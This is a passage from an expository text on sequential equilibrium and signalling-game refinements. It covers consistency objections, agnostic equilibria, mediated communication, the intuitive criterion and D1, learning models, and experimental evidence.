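$$\frac{\mu^m(\text{Weak} \mid \text{plough})}{\mu^m(\text{Medium} \mid \text{plough})} = \frac{\mu^m(\text{Weak} \mid \text{claim})}{\mu^m(\text{Medium} \mid \text{claim})} \times \frac{\sigma^m(\text{plough} \mid \text{Weak})}{\sigma^m(\text{plough} \mid \text{Medium})}.$$

The last factor approaches one because both types plough half the time, and the same equation holds for grazing. If Weak players claim by mistake twice as often as Medium ones, player 1 must be twice as likely to be Weak as Medium after either move. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not preserve this ratio because it starts from probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 after the claim.

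### Objections to consistency

Kreps and Wilson claimed that any consistent belief could come from a single alternative conjecture about the opponents' strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987) gave a counterexample in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. The problem arises in a variant of the door story in which player 2 cannot see the front door. Both players are supposed to lock their doors, and each fails with probability $\varepsilon$. If the alarm sounds, "only the front open" and "only the back open" each have weight $\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)$, while "both open" has weight $\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, player 3 comes to believe that exactly one door is open and that it is equally likely to be either.

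No single conjecture produces this belief. Suppose player 3 thinks that player 1 leaves the front door open with probability $a$ and player 2 independently leaves the back door open with probability $b$. The probability that both are open is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero, but then player 3 would know from the alarm which door was open. Player 3's belief mixes two conjectures, that only player 1 deviated and that only player 2 did.

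Even when a single conjecture exists, it can conflict with what the player expects to happen next. Milchtaich restates an example from Kreps and Ramey in which chance decides whether three players move in the order 1-2-3 or 3-2-1, and nobody learns the order. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, and in every Nash equilibrium both quit, so player 2 should never get to move. If player 2 does move, player 2's equilibrium strategy makes sense only if player 2 considers both orders possible. In a single conjecture that allows both orders, players 1 and 3 each proceed with positive probability, but player 2 is supposed to expect that whichever of them moves next will quit.

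One reply is to accept mixtures of conjectures. As Kreps and Ramey point out, the opponents' strategies are then correlated in the player's mind. In the door story, if player 3 learned that the front door was open, they would conclude that the back door was locked. Such correlation is natural if no move really has probability zero. But then it is harder to explain why consistency excludes other kinds of correlation.

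An example from Milchtaich shows what it excludes. Players 1 to 4 are all supposed to choose R, but player 5 learns that exactly two of them chose L. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the two were players $i$ and $j$. Because players tremble independently, every consistent belief satisfies

$$p_{12}\, p_{34} = p_{13}\, p_{24} = p_{14}\, p_{23}.$$

Player 5 may therefore think all six pairs equally likely. But player 5 cannot believe that the pair was players 1 and 2 or players 3 and 4, with probability one half each, because the first product would be 1/4 and the others 0. This belief seems quite sensible if players 1 and 2 are friends and so are players 3 and 4.

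Consistency is also hard to check, because one suitable sequence shows that an assessment is consistent, but showing that it is inconsistent means ruling out every sequence. Kreps and Wilson suggested a labelling procedure to make checking easier, but they were not satisfied with the definition. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* quotes them asking "What ought to be the definition of a consistent assessment", and reports that Kreps later thought the definition had many hidden problems. Bonanno (2015) objects that consistency is a condition on limits with no clear interpretation.

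Watson observes that applied researchers rarely use sequential equilibrium, because building the sequences is cumbersome, some researchers want to allow more beliefs, and the standard definition does not cover games with infinitely many actions. Manea still prefers it to perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because authors define the latter in different ways.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens also objected in 1986 that apparently irrelevant changes to the tree can change the sequential equilibria. Suppose player 1 chooses Out, Left or Right. If she chooses Left or Right, player 2 chooses l or r without knowing which she chose. The game has the same structure as one in Manea's notes, but the payoffs are invented.

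| Path of play | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2 | 2 |
| Left, l | 0 | 1 |
| Left, r | 0 | 0 |
| Right, l | 1 | 0 |
| Right, r | 3 | 1 |

In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 chooses Out, and player 2 would choose l if player 1 did not, believing that she had gone Left by mistake. If we split player 1's choice into two moves, she first chooses In or Out, and after In she chooses Left or Right. Right is better than Left whatever player 2 does, so after In she goes Right. Player 2 therefore chooses r, and player 1 chooses In and gets 3. The equilibrium with Out disappears, although the players have the same choices and information.

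Manea replies that the two trees may not be equivalent if we take mistakes seriously. A player who chooses In by mistake can still take care to go Right, but a player who has only a single move and means to choose Out may slip to either side. The problem also affects subgame perfect equilibrium, so it does not come from consistency alone.

### Requiring optimality under every consistent belief

In a sequential equilibrium, the strategies must be optimal under at least one consistent belief system. Milchtaich proposes a stricter concept, agnostic sequential equilibrium, which requires them to be optimal under every consistent belief system.

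We can find the relevant beliefs without using trembles. For an information set off the path, we list the minimal sets of deviations that would make it reachable. A set is minimal if removing any deviation from it would make the information set unreachable again. Each minimal set determines a belief by Bayes' rule, if we suppose that those deviations occurred and that everyone otherwise followed their strategies. Milchtaich proves that each of these beliefs is part of some consistent belief system, and that every consistent belief is a mixture of them. Expected payoffs are averages over beliefs, so a strategy that is optimal under each of these beliefs is also optimal under every mixture, and we only have to check the beliefs on the list.

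In the equilibrium of version B where neither type claims, a claim by either type alone would reach player 2, so the beliefs to check are $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. Fighting is best if $w = 1$ but not if $w = 0$, so this equilibrium is not agnostic. The equilibrium where both types claim is agnostic when the prior is one half, and the partly revealing equilibrium is agnostic when it is 0.8, because play reaches every information set in both. Agnostic sequential equilibrium therefore leaves exactly one equilibrium at each of these priors.

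Other games have no agnostic equilibrium, including some where player 1's choice is obvious. If we subtract 2 from all of player 1's payoffs after a claim, neither type would ever claim, whatever player 2 does. But player 2 should still give way to a Strong claimant and fight a Weak one, so no single response to an unexpected claim is best under both beliefs.

Milchtaich's solution is to leave some moves unspecified and predict only what all the remaining strategy profiles have in common. In the modified claim example, the prediction would be that neither type claims, and it would not specify player 2's response.

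This version still makes useful predictions. Suppose a one-dollar bill is in a blue or a yellow box with equal probability. Player 1 knows which box it is in, but only player 2 can open a box, and she can open only one. Player 1 offers to reveal the location for a price. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium the price can be anything from 0 to 1/2, because player 2 may treat any other price as a sign that the money is in the blue box and open that box without paying.

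In the agnostic version, player 1's payoff can only be 1/2. A lower price could be sustained only if player 2 refused all prices between it and 1/2. But an unexpected price in that range might come from a player 1 who knows the money is in the yellow box. In that case, opening the blue box yields nothing and guessing at random yields 1/2 on average, whereas paying a price $p$ below 1/2 yields $1 - p$, which is more than 1/2. Similarly, opening the yellow box without paying yields nothing if the money is in the blue one.

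### Players who talk through a mediator

Players may do better if they can communicate before they act. A mediator is a trusted outsider who receives private reports from the players and sends them private recommendations. A communication equilibrium is a rule for making recommendations under which reporting honestly and following the recommendations is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. By the revelation principle, players can use such rules to achieve any outcome they could achieve in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium with any other form of communication.

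Communication adds moves and information sets to the game, so the recommendations players receive might depend on empty threats. Gerardi and Myerson (2005) show in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* that this cannot happen if every type profile has positive probability. An honest player then never hears a recommendation that is off the equilibrium path, because honest reports by the others could always have produced it. If some type profiles are impossible, however, certain communication equilibria are not sequential.

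In the example, player 1 is type A or B and player 2 is type C or D. Types B and D never occur together, and the other three pairs are equally likely. Only player 1 chooses an action, but player 2 can send a report. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Types | Left | Middle | Right | Mediator recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 | Left |
| A and D | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 | Right |
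| B and C | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | Middle |
| B and D (impossible) | – | – | – | Left |

If the players are honest and obedient, player 1 always gets 1. A player 2 of type C can gain or lose by reporting D. If player 1 is A, the lie changes the recommendation from Left to Right and raises player 2's payoff from 0 to 2. If player 1 is B, the mediator receives the impossible pair of reports B and D and recommends Left, which lowers player 2's payoff from 1 to −1. The two cases are equally likely, so honesty and lying both give player 2 an expected payoff of one half, and player 2 is willing to be honest.

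But a player 1 of type B knows that player 2 must be type C, and would get 1 from Middle and −1 from Left, so obeying the recommendation to go Left is an empty threat. Trembles do not make it credible, because they affect only the players' moves and not those of chance, so the combination of B and D stays impossible. In a sequential equilibrium, type B would choose Middle despite the recommendation, and lying would be worth 3/2 to player 2. Gerardi and Myerson show that no form of communication helps in this game. Type A of player 1 gets one half on average, as she would without a mediator.

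Gerardi and Myerson's second example shows that players may need messages other than type reports. Two recommendations that player 1 should hear only after a mistake require incompatible beliefs. Player 1 should follow one only if he assigns player 2's first type a probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and the other only if he assigns it a probability between 1/9 and 1/3. With ordinary reports, he would hold the same belief after either recommendation. Gerardi and Myerson therefore give player 2 two extra messages. If different types of player 2 tend to send different extra messages by mistake, the two recommendations can lead to different beliefs.

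Players can also form different beliefs if they think the mediator might tremble, or make mistakes. Gerardi and Myerson assume that the mediator never trembles, so an unexpected recommendation always means that another player deviated. Myerson's 1986 concept of sequential communication equilibrium allows mediator trembles. With three or more players, the two approaches allow the same outcomes, because the players' trembles can replace the mediator's. With two players, assuming that the mediator never trembles may allow fewer outcomes.

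### When direct reports are not enough

*The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) studies games in which players learn, act and communicate over several periods and the mediator may tremble. Under a version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium based on a shared conditional probability system, like Merotto and Wolitzky's in the previous section, players can still limit their communication to reporting private information and hearing recommended actions. Under sequential equilibrium, this is sometimes not possible.

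In one of their examples, player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal probability. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 2 learns whether the mediator's choice differs from player 1's, and may then punish player 1. Player 1 gains 1 if she chooses A or B and the mediator chooses the other, loses 3 if she chooses C, and loses 1 if player 2 punishes her. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, unless player 1 chose C and saw p, in which case he loses nothing.

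The mediator wants to recommend A or B to player 1 at random, make the same choice itself, and have player 1 comply. Player 1 will comply if player 2 punishes every mismatch, but player 2 will do this only if certain that player 1 chose C and saw p. With direct communication, player 2 cannot hold this belief. If player 1 chose C by mistake, she would expect punishment, so she would send whatever report made it least likely, whichever signal she saw. Player 2 therefore learns nothing about the signal from a recommendation to punish, and still assigns probability one half to p after C.

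One extra message solves the problem. With probability $1/k$, the mediator gives player 1 a "free pass", which promises to ignore her later report almost always. She then has no reason to lie. If she chooses C by mistake and reports p, the mediator very occasionally breaks the promise and recommends punishment. Let $k$ grow without limit and compare the possible explanations for a recommendation to punish:

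| Explanation | Order of probability |
|---|---|
| Free pass, then C by mistake, then a broken promise after a report of p | $1/k \times 1/k \times 1/k = 1/k^3$ |
| No free pass, and player 1 disobeyed by mistake | $1/k^4$ |

In the limit, the free-pass explanation is infinitely more likely than the other, so player 2 is certain that player 1 chose C and saw p, and is willing to punish. The mediator never gives a free pass in equilibrium, but the possibility of one makes player 2's belief consistent.

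Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the outcomes players can achieve in sequential equilibrium with some form of communication, possibly richer than direct communication, are exactly those of Myerson's sequential communication equilibrium. These are the outcomes of Nash equilibria with direct communication in which no player ever takes a codominated action. An action is codominated if no belief that fits the player's own information could make it worthwhile, given that the other players will avoid codominated actions later. Direct communication is enough to achieve all these outcomes in sequential equilibrium when there is only one player besides the mediator, or when players have private information but no hidden actions.

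### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Without a trustworthy mediator, the players may be able to do the mediator's job by exchanging messages among themselves. Geffner and Halpern's *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* determines how many players this takes when up to $k$ of them may deviate together. They call a sequential equilibrium $k$-resilient if no coalition of at most $k$ players can, at any point in the game, benefit all its members by deviating, given their shared information and beliefs.

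In an ordinary equilibrium, as few as two players may be able to gain by changing their strategies together. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1. If at least two players choose 1, those who chose 1 each receive a payoff of 1 and everyone else receives −1. Otherwise everyone receives 0. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing alone, but any two players can gain by both switching to 1.

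Geffner and Halpern prove that $n$ players can replace the mediator in any $k$-resilient sequential equilibrium if $n > 3k$ and communication is synchronous, meaning that players communicate in rounds and every message arrives before the next round. In an asynchronous system, the condition is $n > 4k$. Messages can then take arbitrarily long, so players cannot tell someone who says nothing from someone whose message is late.

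| Largest coalition, $k$ | Players needed, synchronous | Players needed, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |

Neither bound can be lower in general, since some equilibria with a mediator are impossible to reproduce with fewer players. Dino Gerardi had earlier shown that five players are enough when only one player deviates and communication is synchronous.

The proof starts from a conversation that is already a $k$-resilient Nash equilibrium and specifies beliefs after every unexpected message. Geffner and Halpern use $k$-paranoid beliefs: if a coalition receives messages that the other players should not have sent, its members believe that those players misled only the coalition and are still truthful with one another. The coalition therefore expects the others to finish the conversation correctly whatever it does, and has no reason to abandon its own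 part. For any strategies in the conversation game, a single sequence of trembles produces such beliefs for every coalition of at most $k$ players at once, so the beliefs are consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense.

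## Which beliefs after an unexpected move are reasonable?

Sequential equilibrium rules out few outcomes in signalling games such as the claim example, because it lets the uninformed player (the receiver) hold any belief about the type after a move, or message, that no type of the informed player (the sender) was supposed to choose. The receiver may treat every unexpected message as bad news. Expecting that reaction can deter senders from deviating, so many different patterns of messages can be equilibria. Researchers who apply signalling games therefore usually add a test of which beliefs are reasonable.

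### Spence's education model

In Spence's model, a worker with productivity $\theta$, education $e$ and wage $w$ gets $w - e/\theta$. Education does not raise productivity, and the employer pays the worker her expected productivity. Let productivity be $\theta_L$ with probability $p_L$ and $\theta_H$ with probability $p_H$, where $\theta_L < \theta_H$.

In a pooling equilibrium, both types choose the same education $e^*$, and the employer pays the average productivity, $w^* = p_L\theta_L + p_H\theta_H$. To find every possible $e^*$, Peck, in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, uses the beliefs that deter deviations most. The employer treats any other level of education as proof of low productivity and pays $\theta_L$. The best deviation is then to get no education, and the low type is the more tempted. She stays if $w^* - e^*/\theta_L \geq \theta_L$, which gives

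$$e^* \leq \theta_L\, p_H (\theta_H - \theta_L).$$

In a separating equilibrium, the low type gets no education, since the employer will recognise her anyway. The high type chooses some $e_H$ that the low type does not want to copy and that is still worth the cost to the high type:

$$\theta_L(\theta_H - \theta_L) \leq e_H \leq \theta_H(\theta_H - \theta_L).$$

Suppose productivity is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Both types may then pool on any education level from 0 to ½, or the high type may separate with any level from 1 to 2.

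| Equilibrium | Low type's payoff | High type's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both choose ½ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Low chooses 0, high chooses 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Low chooses 0, high chooses 2 | 1 | 1 |

Peck asks what the employer should believe if a worker in the last of these equilibria chooses slightly less education than the high type, such as 1.9. The low type would get at most 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 from this choice, far less than her equilibrium payoff of 1. The high type could get 2 − 0.95 = 1.05, slightly more than her equilibrium payoff of 1. Only the high type could gain from choosing 1.9, yet the equilibrium depends on the employer concluding that the worker is the low type.

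### Beer or quiche

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published a smaller game with the same problem. Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast but not the type, and decides whether to fight. Player 1 gets 1 for having her preferred breakfast (beer if strong, quiche if weak) and another 2 if there is no fight. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak player 1 or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

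| Path of play | Payoffs if player 1 is strong | Payoffs if player 1 is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, no fight | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Beer, fight | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Quiche, no fight | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Quiche, fight | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two sequential equilibrium outcomes. In one, both types have beer, and in the other, both have quiche. Player 2 does not fight in either, because player 1 is probably strong. In each outcome, one type gives up her favourite breakfast and gets 2. If she switched, and player 2 fought with probability $f$, she would get $3 - 2f$, so she stays only if $f$ is at least one half. As Manea notes, player 2 is willing to fight that often only if, after seeing the unexpected breakfast, they believe that player 1 is weak with probability at least one half.

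### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps proposed that the receiver should rule out types who could not possibly gain from the surprise. Let $U^*(t)$ be type $t$'s equilibrium payoff, and let $m$ be a message that no type sends in equilibrium. For a set of types $K$, let $BR(K, m)$ be the receiver's best replies to $m$, including randomised ones, under all beliefs that give probability only to types in $K$. The types who might gain from $m$, or at least not lose, are

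$$K(m) = \Big\{ t \in T : \max_{\alpha \in BR(T, m)} u_1(t, m, \alpha) \geq U^*(t) \Big\}.$$

For all other types, $m$ is "equilibrium dominated". An equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion if, for some unexpected $m$ with non-empty $K(m)$ and some type $t$,

$$\min_{\alpha \in BR(K(m), m)} u_1(t, m, \alpha) > U^*(t).$$

In other words, once the receiver has ruled out the types who could only lose, some type is sure to gain from sending $m$.

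The quiche equilibrium fails this test. A weak player 1 gets 3 in it and could get at most 2 from beer, so player 2 should conclude that anyone who has beer is strong. Player 2 then has no reason to fight, and a strong player 1 gains by switching from quiche to beer. The beer equilibrium passes because a strong player 1 already gets 3 in it, so an unexpected quiche must come from a weak player 1, and player 2 is right to fight.

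In Spence's model with two types, only the separating equilibrium with the least education passes. With productivities of 1 and 2, any education above 1 is equilibrium dominated for the low type in a separating equilibrium, so the high type never needs more than 1. Pooling equilibria fail. For example, if both types choose no education and get 1.5, the low type could get at most 1.25 by choosing an education of 0.75. The employer should therefore infer that a worker who chooses 0.75 is the high type and pay 2, which gives the high type 1.625, more than it gets from pooling. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) credit Cho and Kreps with the first complete game-theoretic analysis of the model.

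This selection does not depend on the share of low-type workers, which is hard to accept when that share is very small. If it is 1%, pooling without education gives every worker 1.99. The equilibrium that passes gives low types 1 and high types 1.5, so all workers are worse off.

### D1

In the equilibrium of version B where neither type claims, both types get 0. Either type would get 1 from a claim if player 2 gave way, so $K(\text{claim})$ contains both types. Player 2 may therefore believe that a claimant is Weak, and fight in response, so the equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion.

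A stronger test, D1, compares how easily each type is tempted. Let $D(t, m)$ be the set of replies in $BR(T, m)$ that would make type $t$ strictly better off than in equilibrium, and let $D^0(t, m)$ be those that would make her exactly as well off. The receiver must give type $t$ probability zero if there is another type $t'$ such that

$$D(t, m) \cup D^0(t, m) \subseteq D(t', m).$$

D1 rules out type $t$ after an unexpected message $m$ if some other type $t'$ would strictly want to send $m$ whenever $t$ would be willing to. An equilibrium passes D1 if, for every unexpected message, a single reply deters all types from sending it and is a best reply to some belief that puts weight only on the remaining types.

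In version B, the Strong type strictly gains from a claim if player 2's probability of fighting is in $[0, \tfrac12)$, while the Weak type is willing to claim only if it is in $[0, \tfrac13]$. Every fighting probability from 0 to 1 is a best reply to some belief, so the comparison uses both intervals in full. Weak's interval lies inside Strong's, so player 2 must rule out Weak. Player 2 would then give way, so both types would want to claim, and the equilibrium fails.

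*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) imposes a milder restriction with its "divine equilibrium". After an unexpected move, the type less easily tempted to make it may not become more likely than under the prior. When the prior probability of Weak is one half, player 2's belief in Weak after a claim can be at most one half. Player 2 would fight only if that belief were at least two thirds, so the equilibrium without claims fails. When the prior is 0.8, player 2 may keep the prior belief and fight.

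| Prior probability of Weak | Intuitive criterion | Divine equilibrium | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.8 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

D1 also matters in Spence's model when there are three or more types. Suppose productivity is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The two lower types get no education and earn a wage of 1.5, while the top type chooses an education of 3 and earns a wage of 3. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. To show that she is not the lowest type, the middle type would have to choose an education above 1.5, because the lowest type could gain from choosing less than that if it brought a wage of 3. But the employer could then believe she is the middle type and pay her 2, which would leave her with less than 1.25 after the cost of education, compared with the 1.5 she gets in equilibrium.

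Under D1, an education of 0.1 is enough to break the pool. The middle type gains from it at any wage above 1.55, whereas the lowest type needs at least 1.6 and the top type about 2.03. The employer must therefore attribute it to the middle type and pay 2, so the middle type leaves the pool. Wolitzky (2024) reports in *Lecture 3* that D1 selects the separating equilibrium with the least education for any number of types.

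Because D1 compares types in pairs, it can miss cases where different types would gain from different replies. In an example from Wolitzky, a firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker. If hired, the worker chooses how hard to work and wants to match effort to the firm's quality. All firms get 0 from not hiring.

| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
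|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, no firm hires, because the worker would believe that a hiring firm was of low quality and make low effort. If the worker mixed high and low effort so that the low-quality firm was indifferent, the high-quality firm would strictly want to hire but the medium-quality firm would not. If the worker instead mixed medium and low effort, the medium-quality firm would want to hire but the high-quality firm would not. Since no single firm is always more eager to hire than the low-quality one, D1 allows the worker's belief. A stricter test, "never a weak best response" (NWBR), excludes a type if, whenever it is indifferent, some other type strictly gains. This excludes the low-quality firm, so the equilibrium fails the test.

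Even such strict tests usually leave at least one equilibrium. Cho and Sobel (1990) prove that one survives a condition related to D1, using a theorem of Kohlberg and Mertens that guarantees a "stable" outcome. Roughly, an outcome is stable if every small tremble leaves an equilibrium close to it.

### Messages and mistakes

These tests assume that a player who makes an unexpected move chose it deliberately, after comparing what she could gain from it with her equilibrium payoff. But the move could also be a mistake, in which case the types who made it may not be the ones who could gain from it. Manea doubts that mistakes have to be rational in this way.

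The two readings sometimes agree. Mistakes can support either equilibrium only if weak players order the unexpected breakfast by accident at least nine times as often as strong players do. This is easier to believe in the beer equilibrium, where the unexpected breakfast is quiche, the weak players' favourite, than in the quiche equilibrium, where it is beer, which weak players dislike.

In Version B with a prior of 0.8, however, if both types claim by mistake equally often, a claimant is Weak with probability 0.8, so player 2 should fight. D1 instead requires player 2 to be certain that the claimant is Strong. The choice between these beliefs depends on whether player 2 thinks people claim by accident or on purpose, which the description of the game does not specify.

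Cho and Kreps defended their criterion with an imaginary speech in which the person having beer tells player 2 that she must be strong, because a weak person would have no reason to have beer and make this speech. Wolitzky reports an objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the speeches should be part of the game.

Another problem arises after the receiver accepts the speech. In Spence's model, suppose both types pool at 0, and the high type then moves to 0.75 and earns 2. The employer should now realise that anyone still choosing 0 is the low type, and pay her 1. The low type would then prefer 0.75 too, because she would get 1.25 if the employer still paid 2. An education of 0.75 proves high productivity only as long as low types expect the old wage of 1.5 for choosing 0. The argument may therefore show that pooling is fragile without showing what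 would replace it.

One reason to treat an unexpected move as deliberate is forward induction, the principle that a player should look for a rational purpose behind an opponent's past moves. Battigalli uses a version called strong belief in rationality, under which players believe their opponents are rational as long as the moves they have seen allow it. In an example from his *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, one type of player 1 does better by choosing $\ell$ than $r$ whatever player 2 does. In one equilibrium, both types choose $\ell$ because player 2 would think that $r$ probably came from that type. Strong belief in rationality excludes this equilibrium, since only the other type could rationally choose $r$.

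This principle alone is weaker than the intuitive criterion. A weak player 1 could rationally have beer if she expected player 2 to fight anyone who had quiche, because beer without a fight gives her 2 and quiche with a fight gives her 1. To rule out a weak player 1, player 2 must also assume that she expected the quiche equilibrium and its payoff of 3. The same is true in version B, where either type could rationally claim if she expected player 2 to give way.

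Tommaso Denti's approach, which Wolitzky presents, avoids having to judge which beliefs are reasonable after a surprise. Player 2 incurs a small cost to find out what player 1 had for breakfast, and can always reduce it by finding out less. If both types have quiche, player 2 never benefits from checking for beer, so the threat to fight beer drinkers disappears. When the cost is small, player 2 checks imprecisely, strong players have beer, and weak players occasionally have quiche. As the cost goes to zero, so does the probability of quiche.

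### What experience would teach

In learning models, unexpected moves are experiments. An example in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) closely resembles version B. The sender, who is equally likely to be a high or a low type, chooses In or Out. Out gives everyone 0. After In, the receiver chooses Up or Down.

| Sender's type | In, then Up | In, then Down |
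|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Low | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

The receiver prefers Up if she believes the sender is the high type with probability above one third. In one equilibrium, both types choose Out, and the receiver would choose Down if the sender deviated. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion but fails D1.

Suppose one sender of each type plays against the same receiver repeatedly. Senders begin uncertain about how the receiver responds, and each player learns only from their own experience. A sender who chooses Out learns nothing new, so she never goes back to In. Given the same experience, In is worth exactly 1 more to the high type than to the low type, so the high type gives up on In no earlier than the low type. If the high type is patient enough, she tries In many times even if the receiver always answers with Down. The receiver eventually sees that In comes from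 the high type at least as often as from the low type, and switches to Up. In one numerical case, play reaches this outcome when the players' discount factor is at least 0.92. Completely impatient players stay with Out forever.

Fudenberg and He's general model has large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random, learn the outcome of their own matches (including the sender's type) and are eventually replaced by newcomers. They call type $t'$ more compatible with message $m$ than type $t''$ if, against every receiver strategy that makes $m$ at least weakly best for $t''$, it is strictly best for $t'$. They prove that if players are very patient and live very long, the more compatible type sends $m$ at least as often. If some reply to $m$ would also give $t'$ more than her equilibrium payoff, almost all receivers respond to $m$ as if

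$$\frac{\mu(t'' \mid m)}{\mu(t' \mid m)} \leq \frac{q(t'')}{q(t')}.$$

Learning thus supports a limit on beliefs like the one in divine equilibrium, but not D1's requirement of certainty. This limit rules out the quiche equilibrium because it requires player 2 to believe that a person who has beer is strong with probability at least 0.9. In version B, the Strong type is more compatible with claiming, so the limit rules out the equilibrium without claims when the prior is one half. When the prior is 0.8, the limit allows player 2 to fight, so it does not rule out this equilibrium.

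Which beliefs are reasonable also depends on what senders know about the receiver's payoffs. A companion paper, *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017), considers a game like beer–quiche with an extra response that is never best for the receiver. The weak type likes this response more than the strong type does. If senders do not know the receiver's payoffs, weak types may experiment more than strong ones in the hope of getting it, and the result above no longer excludes an equilibrium in which both types stay out. Senders who know the payoffs do not expect that response, so strong types experiment more and the equilibrium fails. When senders know the payoffs, learning implies a condition stricter than the intuitive criterion but weaker than universal divinity, a test close to D1, for equilibria in which the receiver has a strict preference after every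 expected message.

### What people do in the laboratory

In experiments, early experience seems to matter more than the logic of the tests. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt's 1992 study used small games based on Spence's model, with more than one pooling equilibrium. They suspected that the beliefs players form during play could lead them to the less refined equilibrium, and their experiments confirmed this, according to *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*. In a 1993 follow-up, *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, they varied the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed, and this still changed how play adjusted and which equilibrium people reached.

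In the beer–quiche game, players can reach the intuitive equilibrium by learning, even if nobody has thought about dominated messages. If each type starts with her favourite breakfast, player 2 learns to fight people who have quiche, and weak players switch to beer. If weak players instead start with beer and strong ones with quiche, the same process leads to the quiche equilibrium.

The broadest experiment is by Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*. They ran 13 sessions with students at three universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Six participants at a time played in random, anonymous pairs, usually for ten periods per game, and earned an average of about $20 each. Every game had two equally likely types, three messages and three responses. Six of the games each had two equilibria, only one of which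 passed the stricter of two tests. The table gives the share of outcomes in periods six to ten.

| Stricter test | Weaker test | Passes the stricter test | Passes only the weaker test | Neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | Nash equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | Sequential equilibrium | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divine equilibrium | Intuitive criterion | 43% | 10% | 47% |
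| Universal divinity | Divine equilibrium | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| NWBR | Universal divinity | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | NWBR | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The first two rows appear to support the intuitive criterion, but the third does not. Both equilibria in that game pass the criterion, yet together they account for only 53% of outcomes. The fourth row is the closest to version B with a prior of 0.8, where the equilibrium without claims is divine but fails D1. Participants in the fourth row's game showed hardly any preference for the more refined equilibrium. When some of them played for 20 periods, the less refined one led by 47% to 23% in the last ten.

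Most departures from equilibrium came from senders. In both equilibria of these six games, the two types send the same message, but many senders chose the message from the equilibrium that was better for their own type. In the game that tested the intuitive criterion, 90% of one type but only 50% of the other sent the predicted message. Banks and colleagues conclude that no refinement predicted well in every game.

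Other experiments also give only partial support. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms with better information than investors could burn money as a signal. Equilibrium dominance often predicted poorly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone, as pooling is better for workers in Spence's model when low types are rare. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) describe earlier laboratory results on forward induction as mixed.

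### Players who neglect what moves reveal

All the tests so far assume that the receiver understands how the sender's message depends on her type. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's cursed equilibrium (2005) weakens this assumption. A player puts weight $\chi$ on the belief that every type of opponent behaves in the same average way, and weight $1 - \chi$ on the true relationship between type and behavior. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) applies the idea to players who repeatedly rule out actions that cannot be best replies. In one of its examples, this process stops after the first round if $\chi$ is at least one half.

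Eyster and Rabin defined their concept for simultaneous moves, and there are two ways to extend it to game trees. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), players draw correct conclusions from moves they have seen and neglect only what hypothetical events would reveal. A player who has seen an offer to trade therefore understands what it reveals about the other side's information, but a player who must decide before seeing the offer does not. In version B, player 2 responds to a claim they have already seen, so this neglect does not affect their belief.

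In cursed sequential equilibrium, players also learn too little from moves they have seen. If both types behaved like the average, a move would reveal nothing, so the belief after a move is a mixture of the old belief and the one from Bayes' rule:

$$\mu^\chi(t \mid m) = \chi\, q(t) + (1 - \chi)\, \mu(t \mid m).$$

If we form beliefs after surprises from trembles in the same way, and the prior in version B is one half, player 2's belief in Weak after a claim can therefore be at most $\tfrac{\chi}{2} + (1 - \chi) = 1 - \tfrac{\chi}{2}$. The equilibrium without claims requires a belief of at least two thirds, so it exists only if $\chi$ is at most two thirds. If $\chi$ is larger, player 2 cannot believe in Weak strongly enough to fight.

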